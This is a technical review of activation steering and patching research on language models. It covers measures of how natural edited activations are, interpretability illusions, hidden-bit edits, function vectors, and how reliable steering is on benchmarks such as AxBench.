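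The theorem also doesn't strictly hold on a computer, where numbers have finite precision. Llama-3.2-1B's activations have 2,048 entries. With 16 bits per entry, an activation can take at most 2³²⁷⁶⁸ values. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 2³³²¹⁹ prompts of 2,000 tokens, so some of them must share an activation. A typical steered activation may still have no matching prompt, and Mishra and colleagues' searches gave similar results on a model with 4-bit weights. But their proof doesn't settle the question for real models, and they leave both quantisation and approximate matches to future work.

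### How to measure distance from natural activations

A distance of 15 is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the activations. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) expresses steering strength as a fraction of the activation's length, because that length varies considerably with depth and between model families.

Natural activations also vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose their standard deviation is 10 along the first coordinate and 0.1 along the second. A step of length 1 is unremarkable along the first but covers ten standard deviations along the second. The Mahalanobis distance r, which *Genesis Steering* (2026) uses to model how densely activations are packed, corrects for this:

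r² = (h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the natural activations.

Even Mahalanobis distance misses a difference that affects later layers. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, drew synthetic activations from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones, so they should look ordinary by this measure. But natural activations generally grew longer as they passed through the next layers, while the synthetic ones tended to shrink at many layers. At the best layer of each of three models, ranking activations by this change in length alone placed a natural activation above a synthetic one 96.5% to 99.7% of the time.

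Grant and colleagues compared sets of activations using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to match the other. They tested mean-difference vectors, sparse autoencoder reconstructions and Boundless DAS on Llama models. All three produced activations that were further from the natural set than a second sample of natural activations was.

Interchange interventions can produce activations outside the natural set even though every value they insert comes from a real input. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc at a distance of 1.41 from its centre.

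A steered activation can be far from any natural one without this being a problem. For example, adding 1,000 to every entry of a GPT-2 activation moves it far from natural activations but doesn't change the output. Grant and colleagues therefore suggest isolating the part of an edit that departs from nearby natural activations, adding that part to many other activations, and checking whether the output changes. They warn that this test can miss effects that occur only in untested contexts. Whether the test is sufficient also depends on the claim being made, since an edit that doesn't change the output may still disturb the layers between the edit and the output.

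### How later layers respond

Later layers seem to correct some unnatural activations. Finlayson and colleagues moved activations around circles, keeping their length constant, and measured how far apart neighbouring points ended up several layers later. Points around a natural activation spread relatively little, forming regions the team calls basins, and a region of greater spread usually separated two natural activations. Synthetic activations inserted at one layer gradually came to grow at the natural rate, which the team interprets as error correction.

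On this view, steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, refusals and compliant answers occupied different basins along the refusal direction. Moving only the first token of the reply to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal basin made the model refuse. The tokens after it, which were not edited, also fell in the refusal basin, perhaps because the model was continuing a refusal.

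The team also steered Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese, choosing the strength for each token so that the activation landed at the lowest-spread point of the neighbouring basin. On web text from outside the tuning data, the most likely next token was Chinese 77.9% of the time and clearly non-Chinese 6.6% of the time, compared with 74.8% and 8.2% for the best fixed strength. Basins are therefore useful for choosing the strength. But the test checked only the script of the next token, so we don't know whether the method preserved meaning any better.

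### Methods that keep edits close

Several methods improve fluency but have not been shown to make the edit more specific. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model on a billion activations. To correct a steered activation, they mixed it half and half with random noise and used the model to remove the noise in 20 steps, which moved the activation back towards the natural distribution. At the same level of fluency, the corrected text expressed the intended concept more strongly than uncorrected text, both for sparse autoencoder features and for three persona traits.

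Luo and colleagues measure closeness with the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of activations. On Llama 8B, their generated activations scored 5.93 and sparse autoencoder reconstructions scored 6.91, where sampling error alone would give 2.60. But the synthetic Gaussian activations would also score well, because they were built to match the mean and covariance of natural ones, even though later layers treated them very differently. The added noise can also erase information in the activation, and the team suggests giving the diffusion model a noise-free copy to reduce this loss. Their steering tests scored concept and fluency but did not check unrelated properties.

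*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports a similar gain in fluency from guarding against drift in the activation's length or direction, without changing the steering edit. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes a link between distance and poor output in its model, so it isn't independent evidence for that link.

Evidence on specificity comes from simpler tasks. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes attempts to move the mean of a model's predicted number distribution from 300 to 500 while keeping its standard deviation at 100. Moving the activations in a straight line also made the distribution much wider. Moving them along the curve formed by activations for distributions with a standard deviation of 100 shifted the mean and largely preserved the width.

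Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, apply this idea more widely. For questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", they average Llama 3.1 8B's activations for each answer and fit a smooth curve through the averages. Manifold steering replaces the activation with points along this curve, whereas linear steering takes the straight line between two averages. They fit a second curve to the model's unedited output distributions and measure how far steered outputs stray from it, adding up the distance along the path:

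| Task | Linear steering | Manifold steering |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Another experiment tested specificity as well as naturalness. The model read random walks on a grid of arbitrary words and predicted the next word. Moving along one dimension of the fitted surface changed either the predicted row or the predicted column and left the other mostly unchanged. Linear steering instead jumped between the endpoints.

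These are favourable cases because the researchers knew the structure of each concept in advance and the output displayed it directly. They also edited days and months at layer 28, close to the output. Wurgaft and colleagues say that refusal and sycophancy remain to be tested. On artificial data, *Curveball Steering* (2026) found a clear advantage for curved edits only when the natural activations curved strongly, so the benefit for a concept like refusal depends on how strongly its activations curve, which nobody has established.

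Gupta and colleagues found separate day states, which suggests that the points between the averages aren't necessarily natural either. In the four-entry network, the average of the two A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units are zero at that point, so the network outputs B.

Grant and colleagues also use averages, adding a penalty to distributed alignment search for the distance between an edited activation and the average natural activation with the intended variable values. In a small network trained on artificial data, training on a version of this penalty alone cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007 with almost no change in accuracy. The resulting alignments also transferred better to new classes, which is more useful than fluency for learning what the network encodes. But the team notes that a smaller distance doesn't rule out an active hidden pathway.

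### Whether naturalness narrows the choice of edit

Suppose the later layers depend only on the first coordinate of a two-dimensional activation, and a researcher wants to set that coordinate to 2. Every activation (2, y) gives the same output. If natural activations lie on the curve y = x², only (2, 4) is natural, so requiring the steered activation to be natural determines y. If they fill the whole plane, this requirement doesn't rule out any value of y.

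Wurgaft and colleagues have some evidence for the first situation. They started from a natural path through output distributions and searched for activations that would produce it. The activations they found followed the fitted curve better than a straight line did. For weekdays, the R² was 0.77 for the activations and 0.42 for the straight line. For ages, it was 0.47 and 0.24.

However, they searched only 32 dimensions, chosen because natural activations vary most along them, and computed R² only in the directions the curve occupies. The output for weekdays has eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. These sum to one, so they impose at most seven first-order constraints, which leaves at least 25 of the 32 dimensions free. The search shows that an optimiser can find natural-looking solutions, but does not show that they are the only ones.

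Much ambiguity may remain even among natural-looking edits. If later layers draw nearby activations together, forming a basin, edits that land in different parts of the same basin may be hard to tell apart by their outputs.

The most natural edit can also be the wrong one. In the earlier example, formality and length had the steering vectors (2, 0) and (1, 1). If every real text had equal amounts of both, all natural activations would lie on the line through the origin and (3, 1), and the only natural edits would change both concepts together. Adding (2, 0) changes formality alone, but it moves the activation off that line. To separate two concepts that always occur together, a researcher therefore has to use an unnatural activation and then check what the later layers do with it.

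## Whether the model computes with the edited value

Suppose a model keeps a running total, and an edit changes that total from 3 to 5. If the model uses the edited total, it outputs 7 when the next instruction is "add 2" and 9 when it is "add 4". An edit that only promotes the token "7" gives 7 for both instructions. A researcher who tested only "add 2" therefore couldn't tell whether the model computes with the edited total.

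### Patching through a dormant pathway

A patch can produce the right answer through a part of the network that is normally inactive. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that turns a number x into the activation (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third entry carries the input to the output. The first entry also varies with the input, but the output doesn't depend on it, so they call it causally disconnected. The second entry could change the output but is zero for every input, so they call it dormant.

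Take 1 as the base input and 5 as the source. Patching along a direction replaces the base activation's component along that direction with the source's:

| Patched direction | Activation after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Third entry: (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First entry: (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second entry: (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second together: (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

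Patching the first or second entry alone has no effect, but patching along the direction between them works as well as patching the third entry. The first entry supplies the difference between the two inputs, and the patch writes half of that difference into the second entry, which affects the output. Requiring natural activations wouldn't expose the problem, because it would rule out both patches. Every natural activation has the form (x, 0, x), but patching the third entry gives (1, 0, 5) and patching along the direction gives (3, 2, 1).

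Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 on indirect object identification, where the model should complete a sentence with whichever of two names has appeared only once. Wang and colleagues had already found that attention heads, which move information between token positions, encode in layers 7 and 8 whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this information to output the other name. Wang and colleagues also found that the MLP in layer 8, a block that transforms each position separately, contributed little. This MLP has 3,072 hidden entries and 768 outputs, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation don't affect its output.

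The team used distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn one direction in the MLP's hidden activation and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% removes the preference and more than 100% reverses it:

| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
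| Learned direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that can't affect the output by itself, and patching the whole activation slightly helps the model answer correctly. In the residual stream, all three patches work.

The team found no direction in the residual stream that leaves all later components unaffected, so they could not compute an exact null space there. Instead, they used the directions that don't affect the three most important name-choosing heads. Their failure to find a direction that works for all later components is also evidence against the large shared null space that Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument depends on, at least in GPT-2.

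### Whether the effect is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that removing the null-space part would also discredit the direction that everyone accepts in the small network, the third-entry direction. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so this direction splits into (0, 0.4, 0.2), parallel to the weights, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), in the null space. Patching with the first part alone changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains. The same calculation leaves 40% for the supposedly illusory direction, so the test wrongly favours it over the accepted one.

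Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the remaining part to length one, which restores the full effect for both directions because each becomes the direction of the output weights. Wu and colleagues, who point out the rescaling, expect it to make the problem worse instead. With or without rescaling, the test can't identify the faithful direction in this network. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs instead of one and patching the whole MLP gives separate evidence.

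Wu and colleagues also doubt that the MLP direction has much effect. Patching it changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream direction. They point out that halving the model's preference can be a trivial change, such as lowering the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 normally gives the correct name about 33 times the probability of the other name, and reducing the log odds by 46.7% would lower this ratio to about 6.5. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, since several components carry the signal.

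In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained directions that made GPT2-XL change a fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. They used a single pair of facts for each direction. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction may only have learned to return the source's answer, and this objection is stronger here than in the name task, where Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on new names and sentence templates.

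Wu and colleagues largely agree with Makelov and colleagues on the GPT-2 data. They repeated the name experiment and got 70% for the residual stream and 4% for the MLP. The two groups disagree about what the data mean. The MLP might contain two subspaces that both carry the signal and normally cancel, in which case patching one would reveal something real. Wu and colleagues say that confirmed cases would be "interesting evidence of latent causal structure". Makelov and colleagues consider cancellation unlikely because, when they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they could find directions that worked even better. This is a good reason not to conclude that the trained MLP represents name order.

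### When a part has more effect than the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose measuring the disputed effect by comparing a learned patch with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. To first order, the effects of orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect.

For example, suppose the source and base activations differ by (1, 0), and the output equals the second coordinate. Patching the whole activation has no effect on the output. Patching along (0.71, 0.71) adds (0.5, 0.5) and raises the output by 0.5, while patching along (0.71, −0.71) adds (0.5, −0.5) and lowers it by 0.5. Both directions again combine a disconnected direction (the first coordinate) with a dormant one (the second). Researchers usually train DAS with cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling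 as the effect grows, so training tends to select directions like (0.71, 0.71).

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained this way on movie reviews moved the final activation's answer three times as far as replacing the whole activation did. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the training objective, so that the direction was trained to match the effect of replacing the whole activation. This removed most of the excess, both in the final activation and at earlier layers.

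Makelov and colleagues recommended patching the residual stream to avoid illusions, and *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) cites this advice to defend its own patches. But Tanyel and Ayvaz found the excess in the residual stream, so patching there is not enough to avoid illusions. A difference-of-means vector has the advantage of not being trained to maximise an effect. Under simplifying assumptions, patching along it has the same first-order effect as patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz didn't test steering, which adds the vector at a strength the researcher chooses.

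### Editing a hidden bit

A patch could match the effect of the whole activation and still not show that later layers use the edited value in the right way. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this with a task whose rules determine what should happen after an edit. Each state consists of two visible bits and one hidden bit. There are four moves, and in one version of the task, two of them can be written as follows:

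- **Q** flips the first visible bit. It also flips the hidden bit if the first visible bit was 1.
- **T** flips the second visible bit. It also flips the hidden bit if the two visible bits were different.

If the visible bits start at 00 and the hidden bit at 0, playing Q and then T leads to 10 with hidden bit 0, then 11 with hidden bit 1. Playing T and then Q leads to 01 with hidden bit 0, then 11 with hidden bit 0. The visible bits end up the same, but the hidden bit depends on the order. The states and moves of this version form the quaternion group Q₈. A second version uses D₈, the symmetries of a square, and has slightly different rules for the hidden bit.

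The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write out the state after every move. They then edited the activation at layer 12, at the position of the token for the current hidden bit. The edit added the difference between the model's mean activations for the two hidden values, restricted to a subspace of rank 16. The text itself did not change. If the current state is 11 with hidden bit 1, the edit should make the model continue as if the hidden bit were 0:

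| Next move | Correct next state without the edit | Correct next state after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 01, hidden bit 0 | 01, hidden bit 1 |
| T | 10, hidden bit 1 | 10, hidden bit 0 |

The model's next hidden bit matched the edited state in 80% of cases for Q₈ and 91% for D₈. Edits of the same rank in a random subspace, or in directions orthogonal to the chosen subspace, produced a match only about 2% of the time.

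Two controls tested whether the model computes with the edited state or whether the edit only pushes it towards a particular answer. One of them, the move-swap control, kept the edited state fixed and changed the next move. In the example, an edit that only pushed the model towards writing "1" would give the right answer after Q but the wrong one after T. The model's prediction fitted the actual move more often than the alternative move, by 57 percentage points for Q₈ and 68 for D₈.

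The conflicting-continuation control tests whether an edit also copies over the next state. The prompt lists all the moves in advance, so the activation for one state might already contain the state that follows. The control inserts an activation from a real occurrence of the edited state, taken from a prompt whose next move led to a different hidden bit than the current prompt's next move does. For example, the activation for 11 with hidden bit 0 might come from a prompt where T came next, which leaves the hidden bit at 0. If the current prompt continues with Q, the correct hidden bit is 1. The model gave the correct hidden bit in 80% of cases for Q₈ and 90% for D₈, and otherwise gave the next hidden bit from the source prompt.

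The results were stronger in Mistral-7B, where 93% and 94% of predictions matched the edited state. When Qwen generated the preceding states itself, the match rate was somewhat lower for Q₈, at 66%, but stayed at 90% for D₈. The final answer also followed the edit in 72% and 85% of these cases.

This is much better evidence that the model computes with the edited value than a changed answer would be. However, the model could still be reversing its original prediction instead of applying the move to the edited state. Both give the same answer here because there is only one hidden bit, and under these rules flipping its current value always flips its next value. A hidden variable with three or more values could distinguish the two explanations.

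The team also traced the edit's route through the model. For Q₈, disabling the single attention connection from the edited token to the position that predicts the next state removed 94% of the edit's effect. With that connection disabled, the model still got 82% of ordinary predictions right, so it probably has another way to obtain the hidden bit. For D₈, disabling any single connection removed at most 24% of the effect, and disabling a set of four removed 69%.

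The edit has the same form as steering, since it adds a difference of means. But its direction depends on the current state, and it is no larger than the natural difference between two states. It worked only after training on written states. The original Qwen model and a version fine-tuned only on final answers stayed at chance.

### Function vectors

Shih and colleagues then asked whether a standard steering method works in the same way. They chose function vectors, which *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced as a way to make a model perform a task without valid examples. To build one for English-to-Spanish translation, a researcher proceeds as follows:

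1. Write prompts with correct examples, such as "dog → perro" and "cat → gato", followed by a new English word.
2. Make shuffled versions with the answers swapped, such as "dog → gato" and "cat → perro", so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Record each attention head's average output on the correct prompts, insert it into the shuffled prompts, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
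4. Combine the average outputs of the most effective heads into one vector.

On the Q₈ task, a similar function vector produced the intended next state in 64% of cases, not far below the 80% for the hidden-bit edit. But the two edits had a median cosine similarity of only 0.25, and 6% to 13% of the function vector's squared length lay in the subspace of the hidden-bit edit. Shih and colleagues conclude that the vector does not write directly to the hidden bit.

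A direct write is more plausible than this suggests, because the function vector edit was also 2.19 times as long as the hidden-bit edit. Its component in the subspace was therefore roughly 50% to 80% as long as the hidden-bit edit, which might be enough to flip the bit. Removing that component and steering with the rest would determine whether the function vector edit writes the bit directly.

### Steering at natural size

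Ordinary language tasks have no known rule for what should happen after an edit, so the team tested two weaker predictions. If a function vector recreates the activation that the model would have on a correct prompt, then inserting that activation should also work, and the vector should work when its length is only that of the natural difference between activations on correct and shuffled prompts.

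They used Qwen2.5-7B to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense and Llama-3.1-8B to translate English into Spanish, with 64 new prompts for each. As a reference, they replaced the activation at the last token with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every layer after it. This gave the right answer every time. It is bound to restore the correct prompt's next-token prediction, since the activation after the last layer determines the logits. The other results are percentages of the reference gain in log probability for the correct answer over an alternative:

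| Edit at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Activation from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Natural difference, stretched to the function vector's length | 61% | −10% |
| Average natural difference, stretched | 61% | 9% |
| Function vector for another task, same length | 67% | −3% |
| Random vector, same length | 18% | −32% |

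At full strength, the steering vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At natural size they had almost no effect, and the real activation from the correct prompt also had almost no effect. Steering therefore didn't work by recreating the natural activation at that layer.

Llama responded only to the vector for translation. Qwen responded to the vector chosen for the past tense, but at least as strongly to three other directions, including the vector for a different task. Its response is therefore poor evidence that the chosen vector represents the past tense. The models performed different tasks, so these results don't support a general comparison of Llama and Qwen.

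The single-layer test also has a timing problem, because the team added the vectors after layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama but built them from attention heads in later layers. The natural activation may not yet contain what those heads will add. The earlier examples in the prompt also remained shuffled, and later layers could still attend to them. Inserting the correct activation after the selected heads had run would test more fairly whether the model has a natural task state at the last token. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that such a state could be elsewhere in the model or form in later layers.

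*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that function vectors can make a model perform a task even when the model's output matrix can't decode the task information from the intermediate activation. Later layers could still convert that information into a form the matrix can decode, so this doesn't show that the vector bypasses the model's usual computation.

### What happens to the vector afterwards

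In another experiment, the team added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the model had quickly turned the vector into a separate representation of the task, the effect should have survived the subtraction. In all 14 cases, the effect disappeared unless the team waited until layers 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama to subtract the vector. But this result doesn't rule out a state that later layers keep reading from the vector, since the subtraction would erase that state too.

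Changing the answer labels gave clearer evidence against one explanation. The team kept the task the same but used two arbitrary labels for the answers, and swapped which label was correct. A vector that promoted "the correct answer" should have followed the swap. Let g₀ be the change in the log odds of label 0 over label 1 when label 0 is correct, and g₁ the change when label 1 is correct. Then

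S = (g₀ − g₁)/2, T = (g₀ + g₁)/2,

where S measures how far the effect follows the correct answer and T how far it stays with the same label. For Qwen, S was −0.32 and T was −1.09, which gives g₀ = −1.41 and g₁ = −0.78. On average, steering pushed towards label 1 whether or not it was correct. For Llama, S was −0.25 and T was 0.23, so its vectors did not follow the correct answer either. Without steering, Qwen followed the swapped labels in 93% of cases and Llama in 70%.

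### Concepts without a known next step

These experiments show that an edit can change a value a model computes with, and that steering can succeed without changing such a value, but they don't measure how often either happens. The hidden-bit results come from models that the team had trained to write out each state. The function-vector comparison covers one task and layer per model, which the team selected because steering worked well there.

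Few concepts in steering research have a rule as precise as "apply the next move", but arithmetic does. When Feucht and colleagues patched part of a month question into a plain addition prompt, Llama usually output the predicted sum, which suggests that it used the patched value in a new calculation without any special training. For formality or refusal, a researcher would first have to specify how changing the concept should affect several later decisions, then check that the effect varies with context as predicted. A higher formality score in the next paragraph would not be enough, because it could occur whether or not the model computed with the edited value.

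## Whether steering has its intended effect

For concepts without a known next step, researchers usually measure the behaviour itself. One overall score can hide very different results, so it helps to separate four measurements:

- **Average effect:** how much the behaviour score changes, averaged over inputs.
- **Consistency:** the share of inputs on which the score moves the intended way.
- **Specificity:** how far the effect depends on the chosen direction and leaves other properties unchanged.
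- **Transfer:** how much of the effect remains on prompts unlike the training prompts.

Suppose each question has one answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. A common score is the logit of the first answer minus the logit of the second, so a positive score means that the model prefers the answer with the behaviour. Six questions might give these scores:

| Question | Without steering | With steering | Change |
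|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1 | +3 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | +2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | +1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

The average rises by 1, and the model now prefers the intended answer on five questions instead of four. But on two of the six questions, steering moved the model away from the intended answer. If the model responds linearly, doubling the steering strength doubles both the average effect and these two shifts in the wrong direction.

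If random vectors of the same length raised the average by 0.8, the choice of direction would account for only 0.2 of the improvement. If the original vector raised the average by 0.6 under a new system prompt, and a vector computed under that prompt raised it by 1.2, the transfer would be 50%.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to examine steering input by input, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They computed difference-of-means vectors for 40 multiple-choice datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, and measured how fast the score rose as the steering strength went from −1.5 to 1.5. The effect varied widely within every dataset. In several, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs.

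The answer letters explain part of this variation. The team had randomised whether A or B stood for the behaviour so that the vector would not simply encode a letter, but the models were still easier to steer towards one letter than the other. The favoured letter depended on the dataset. Suppose the behaviour contributes 0.5 to the effect, and the letter adds or subtracts 2. Half of the inputs then change by 2.5 and the other half by −1.5. The average over a balanced test set is still 0.5, so it does not show the problem. In many datasets, however, most of the variation remained unexplained.

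The vectors' transfer to new prompts was better than their consistency. When Tan and colleagues added instructions to the system or user message, steering mostly kept working on the datasets where it had worked well before, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. The effect shrank on average, though, which a rank correlation doesn't measure. Vectors also tended to transfer less well when the unsteered model behaved differently under the original and changed prompts. This matters because people often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

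Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether better training prompts would make steering more reliable. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets, with 250 training pairs and 500 test questions for each. Their seven prompt types used different combinations of an answer already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Every type had a positive average effect, and none was clearly best. Steering had the opposite of its intended effect on about a third of all inputs, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

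The vectors themselves were often very different. Those built from the same questions with different prompt types had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Braun's thesis, which extends the same experiment, contains evidence against taking these differences as support for Venkatesh and Kurapath's claim that many directions are equivalent. Across datasets, the average effects of many prompt types had correlations above 0.8, but across individual questions the correlations were much more mixed, and some were negative. Two vectors that help on different questions are not observationally equivalent, even if their average effects are the same.

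### Agreement among the training differences

Braun also looked for properties of the training activations that predict which behaviours a vector can steer. The steering vector v is the mean of the differences dᵢ between the two activations in each pair i. The agreement of these differences is their average cosine with v. Datasets with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way.

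Agreement shows how much the differences cancel when they are averaged. If all N of them have the same length L, the average cosine is

(1/N) Σᵢ dᵢ·v / (L|v|) = |v|/L.

In the datasets that steered best, a typical difference was about twice as long as v, and in the worst it was more than four times as long. Since lengths varied fairly little within a dataset, these ratios correspond to an agreement of roughly 0.5 in the best datasets and less than 0.25 in the worst.

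Low agreement makes steering unreliable. For example, suppose three pairs have the differences (3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, 0), whose mean is v = (1, 0). The dot products of the differences with v are 3, 3 and −3. Adding a small positive multiple of v therefore moves the first two activations towards their partners and the third away from its partner. If the later layers respond accordingly, steering works on average but fails on the third input.

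High agreement doesn't show that v is the only direction for the behaviour, or even the right one. Any difference that is consistent across the pairs raises agreement, even if it isn't part of the concept, as with length in the earlier formality example.

The prompt experiment seems to include a real case of this. Adding instructions to the training prompts made the differences agree much more with each other. With instructions and no answer filled in, the vector from ten pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs on most datasets. But steering did not become more reliable, perhaps because part of what the pairs now shared was the wording of the instructions. Braun describes the link between agreement and reliability as a correlation, and suggests that both may result from the model having a coherent linear representation of the behaviour.

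Braun also reports that for poorly steerable datasets, the two groups of activations overlapped along v, but a trained linear classifier separated them completely. This is weak evidence that a better direction exists, because the classifier was fitted to the same 1,000 activations it separated. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points, even if the labels are random.

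### Traits and identities

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting for 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B. They built each vector from five prompts that encouraged the behaviour and five that didn't, each combined with 20 questions, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 0 to 100. These are the average scores for four of their five categories:

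| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Types of person, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

These results suggest that a vector can strengthen a disposition the model already has but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. Steering improved trait scores, but its replies were much less relevant and coherent than those from prompting. Across all trials, the average score for relevance to the question was 44.0 with steering and at least 78.6 with prompting. Coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. These low scores make some of the gains hard to interpret. The hallucination score was more than 60 points higher with steering than with prompting, but a judge might count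 an incoherent or irrelevant reply as a hallucination.

Bas and Novak found practically no correlation (−0.045) between steering success and the size of the average difference between positive and negative examples. This doesn't contradict Braun, who measured agreement in direction. An average difference of length 2 could come from individual differences of length 2 that all point the same way, or from differences of length 10 that mostly cancel.

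### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

AxBench tests steering on a wider range of concepts. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, took 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE features and tried to make Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B work each one into replies to ordinary instructions. A judge model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

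3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

which is zero if any of the three is zero. A reply with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, but a fluent and relevant reply that leaves out the concept gets 0.

The benchmark also measures how well each method detects a concept in text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are averages over two layers of each model:

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
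| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained both to detect and to steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The probe is among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Yao and colleagues' distinction between the two kinds of vector offers one explanation, since a probe's weights are meant for taking dot products with activations, not for being added to them.

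The training data may also have put the difference-of-means vectors at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples that contained the concept, while the Gemma model being steered wrote those that didn't. Each vector could therefore include the difference between the two models' writing styles, a confound like length in the formality example. Wu and colleagues say that shallow automatic feature descriptions partly explain the poor SAE scores.

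Later work improved the SAE results. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that choosing features by their effect on the output nearly tripled the steering score on Gemma-2-9B. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and got scores close to those of LoRA, though below prompting. However, they kept only the best-matching pairs of features and tags, so they tested concepts that the SAE represented well instead of the original 500. Prompting also scored higher on these simpler labels than on the original concepts.

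Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, studied what prompting does to activations. They generated a reply with a steering prompt, ran the same reply through the model without that prompt, and subtracted the activations. The prompt had changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. They therefore trained an edit whose strength depends on the activation:

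h → h + α max(0, w·h + b) v,

where w and b are learned. They report that their best versions, some of which edit every layer, compare favourably with prompting on AxBench.

A newer method keeps the fixed vector but chooses it differently. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (October 2026) reports AxBench scores 75% to 151% above difference of means, or 0.36 to 0.47 points, using one direction at one layer. Prompting still did better on AxBench, but the new method beat prompting on truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models tested. A 75% gain of at least 0.36 points implies a difference-of-means score of at least 0.48, while the highest such score in the original AxBench was 0.322. Scores from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, even on the same benchmark.

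According to *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), AxBench checks for side effects only through fluency and instruction following. The paper also describes two newer benchmarks that widen the tests in other ways. SteerEval covers more kinds of behaviour at different levels of detail, and CLaS-Bench covers 32 languages.

### Side effects on other concepts

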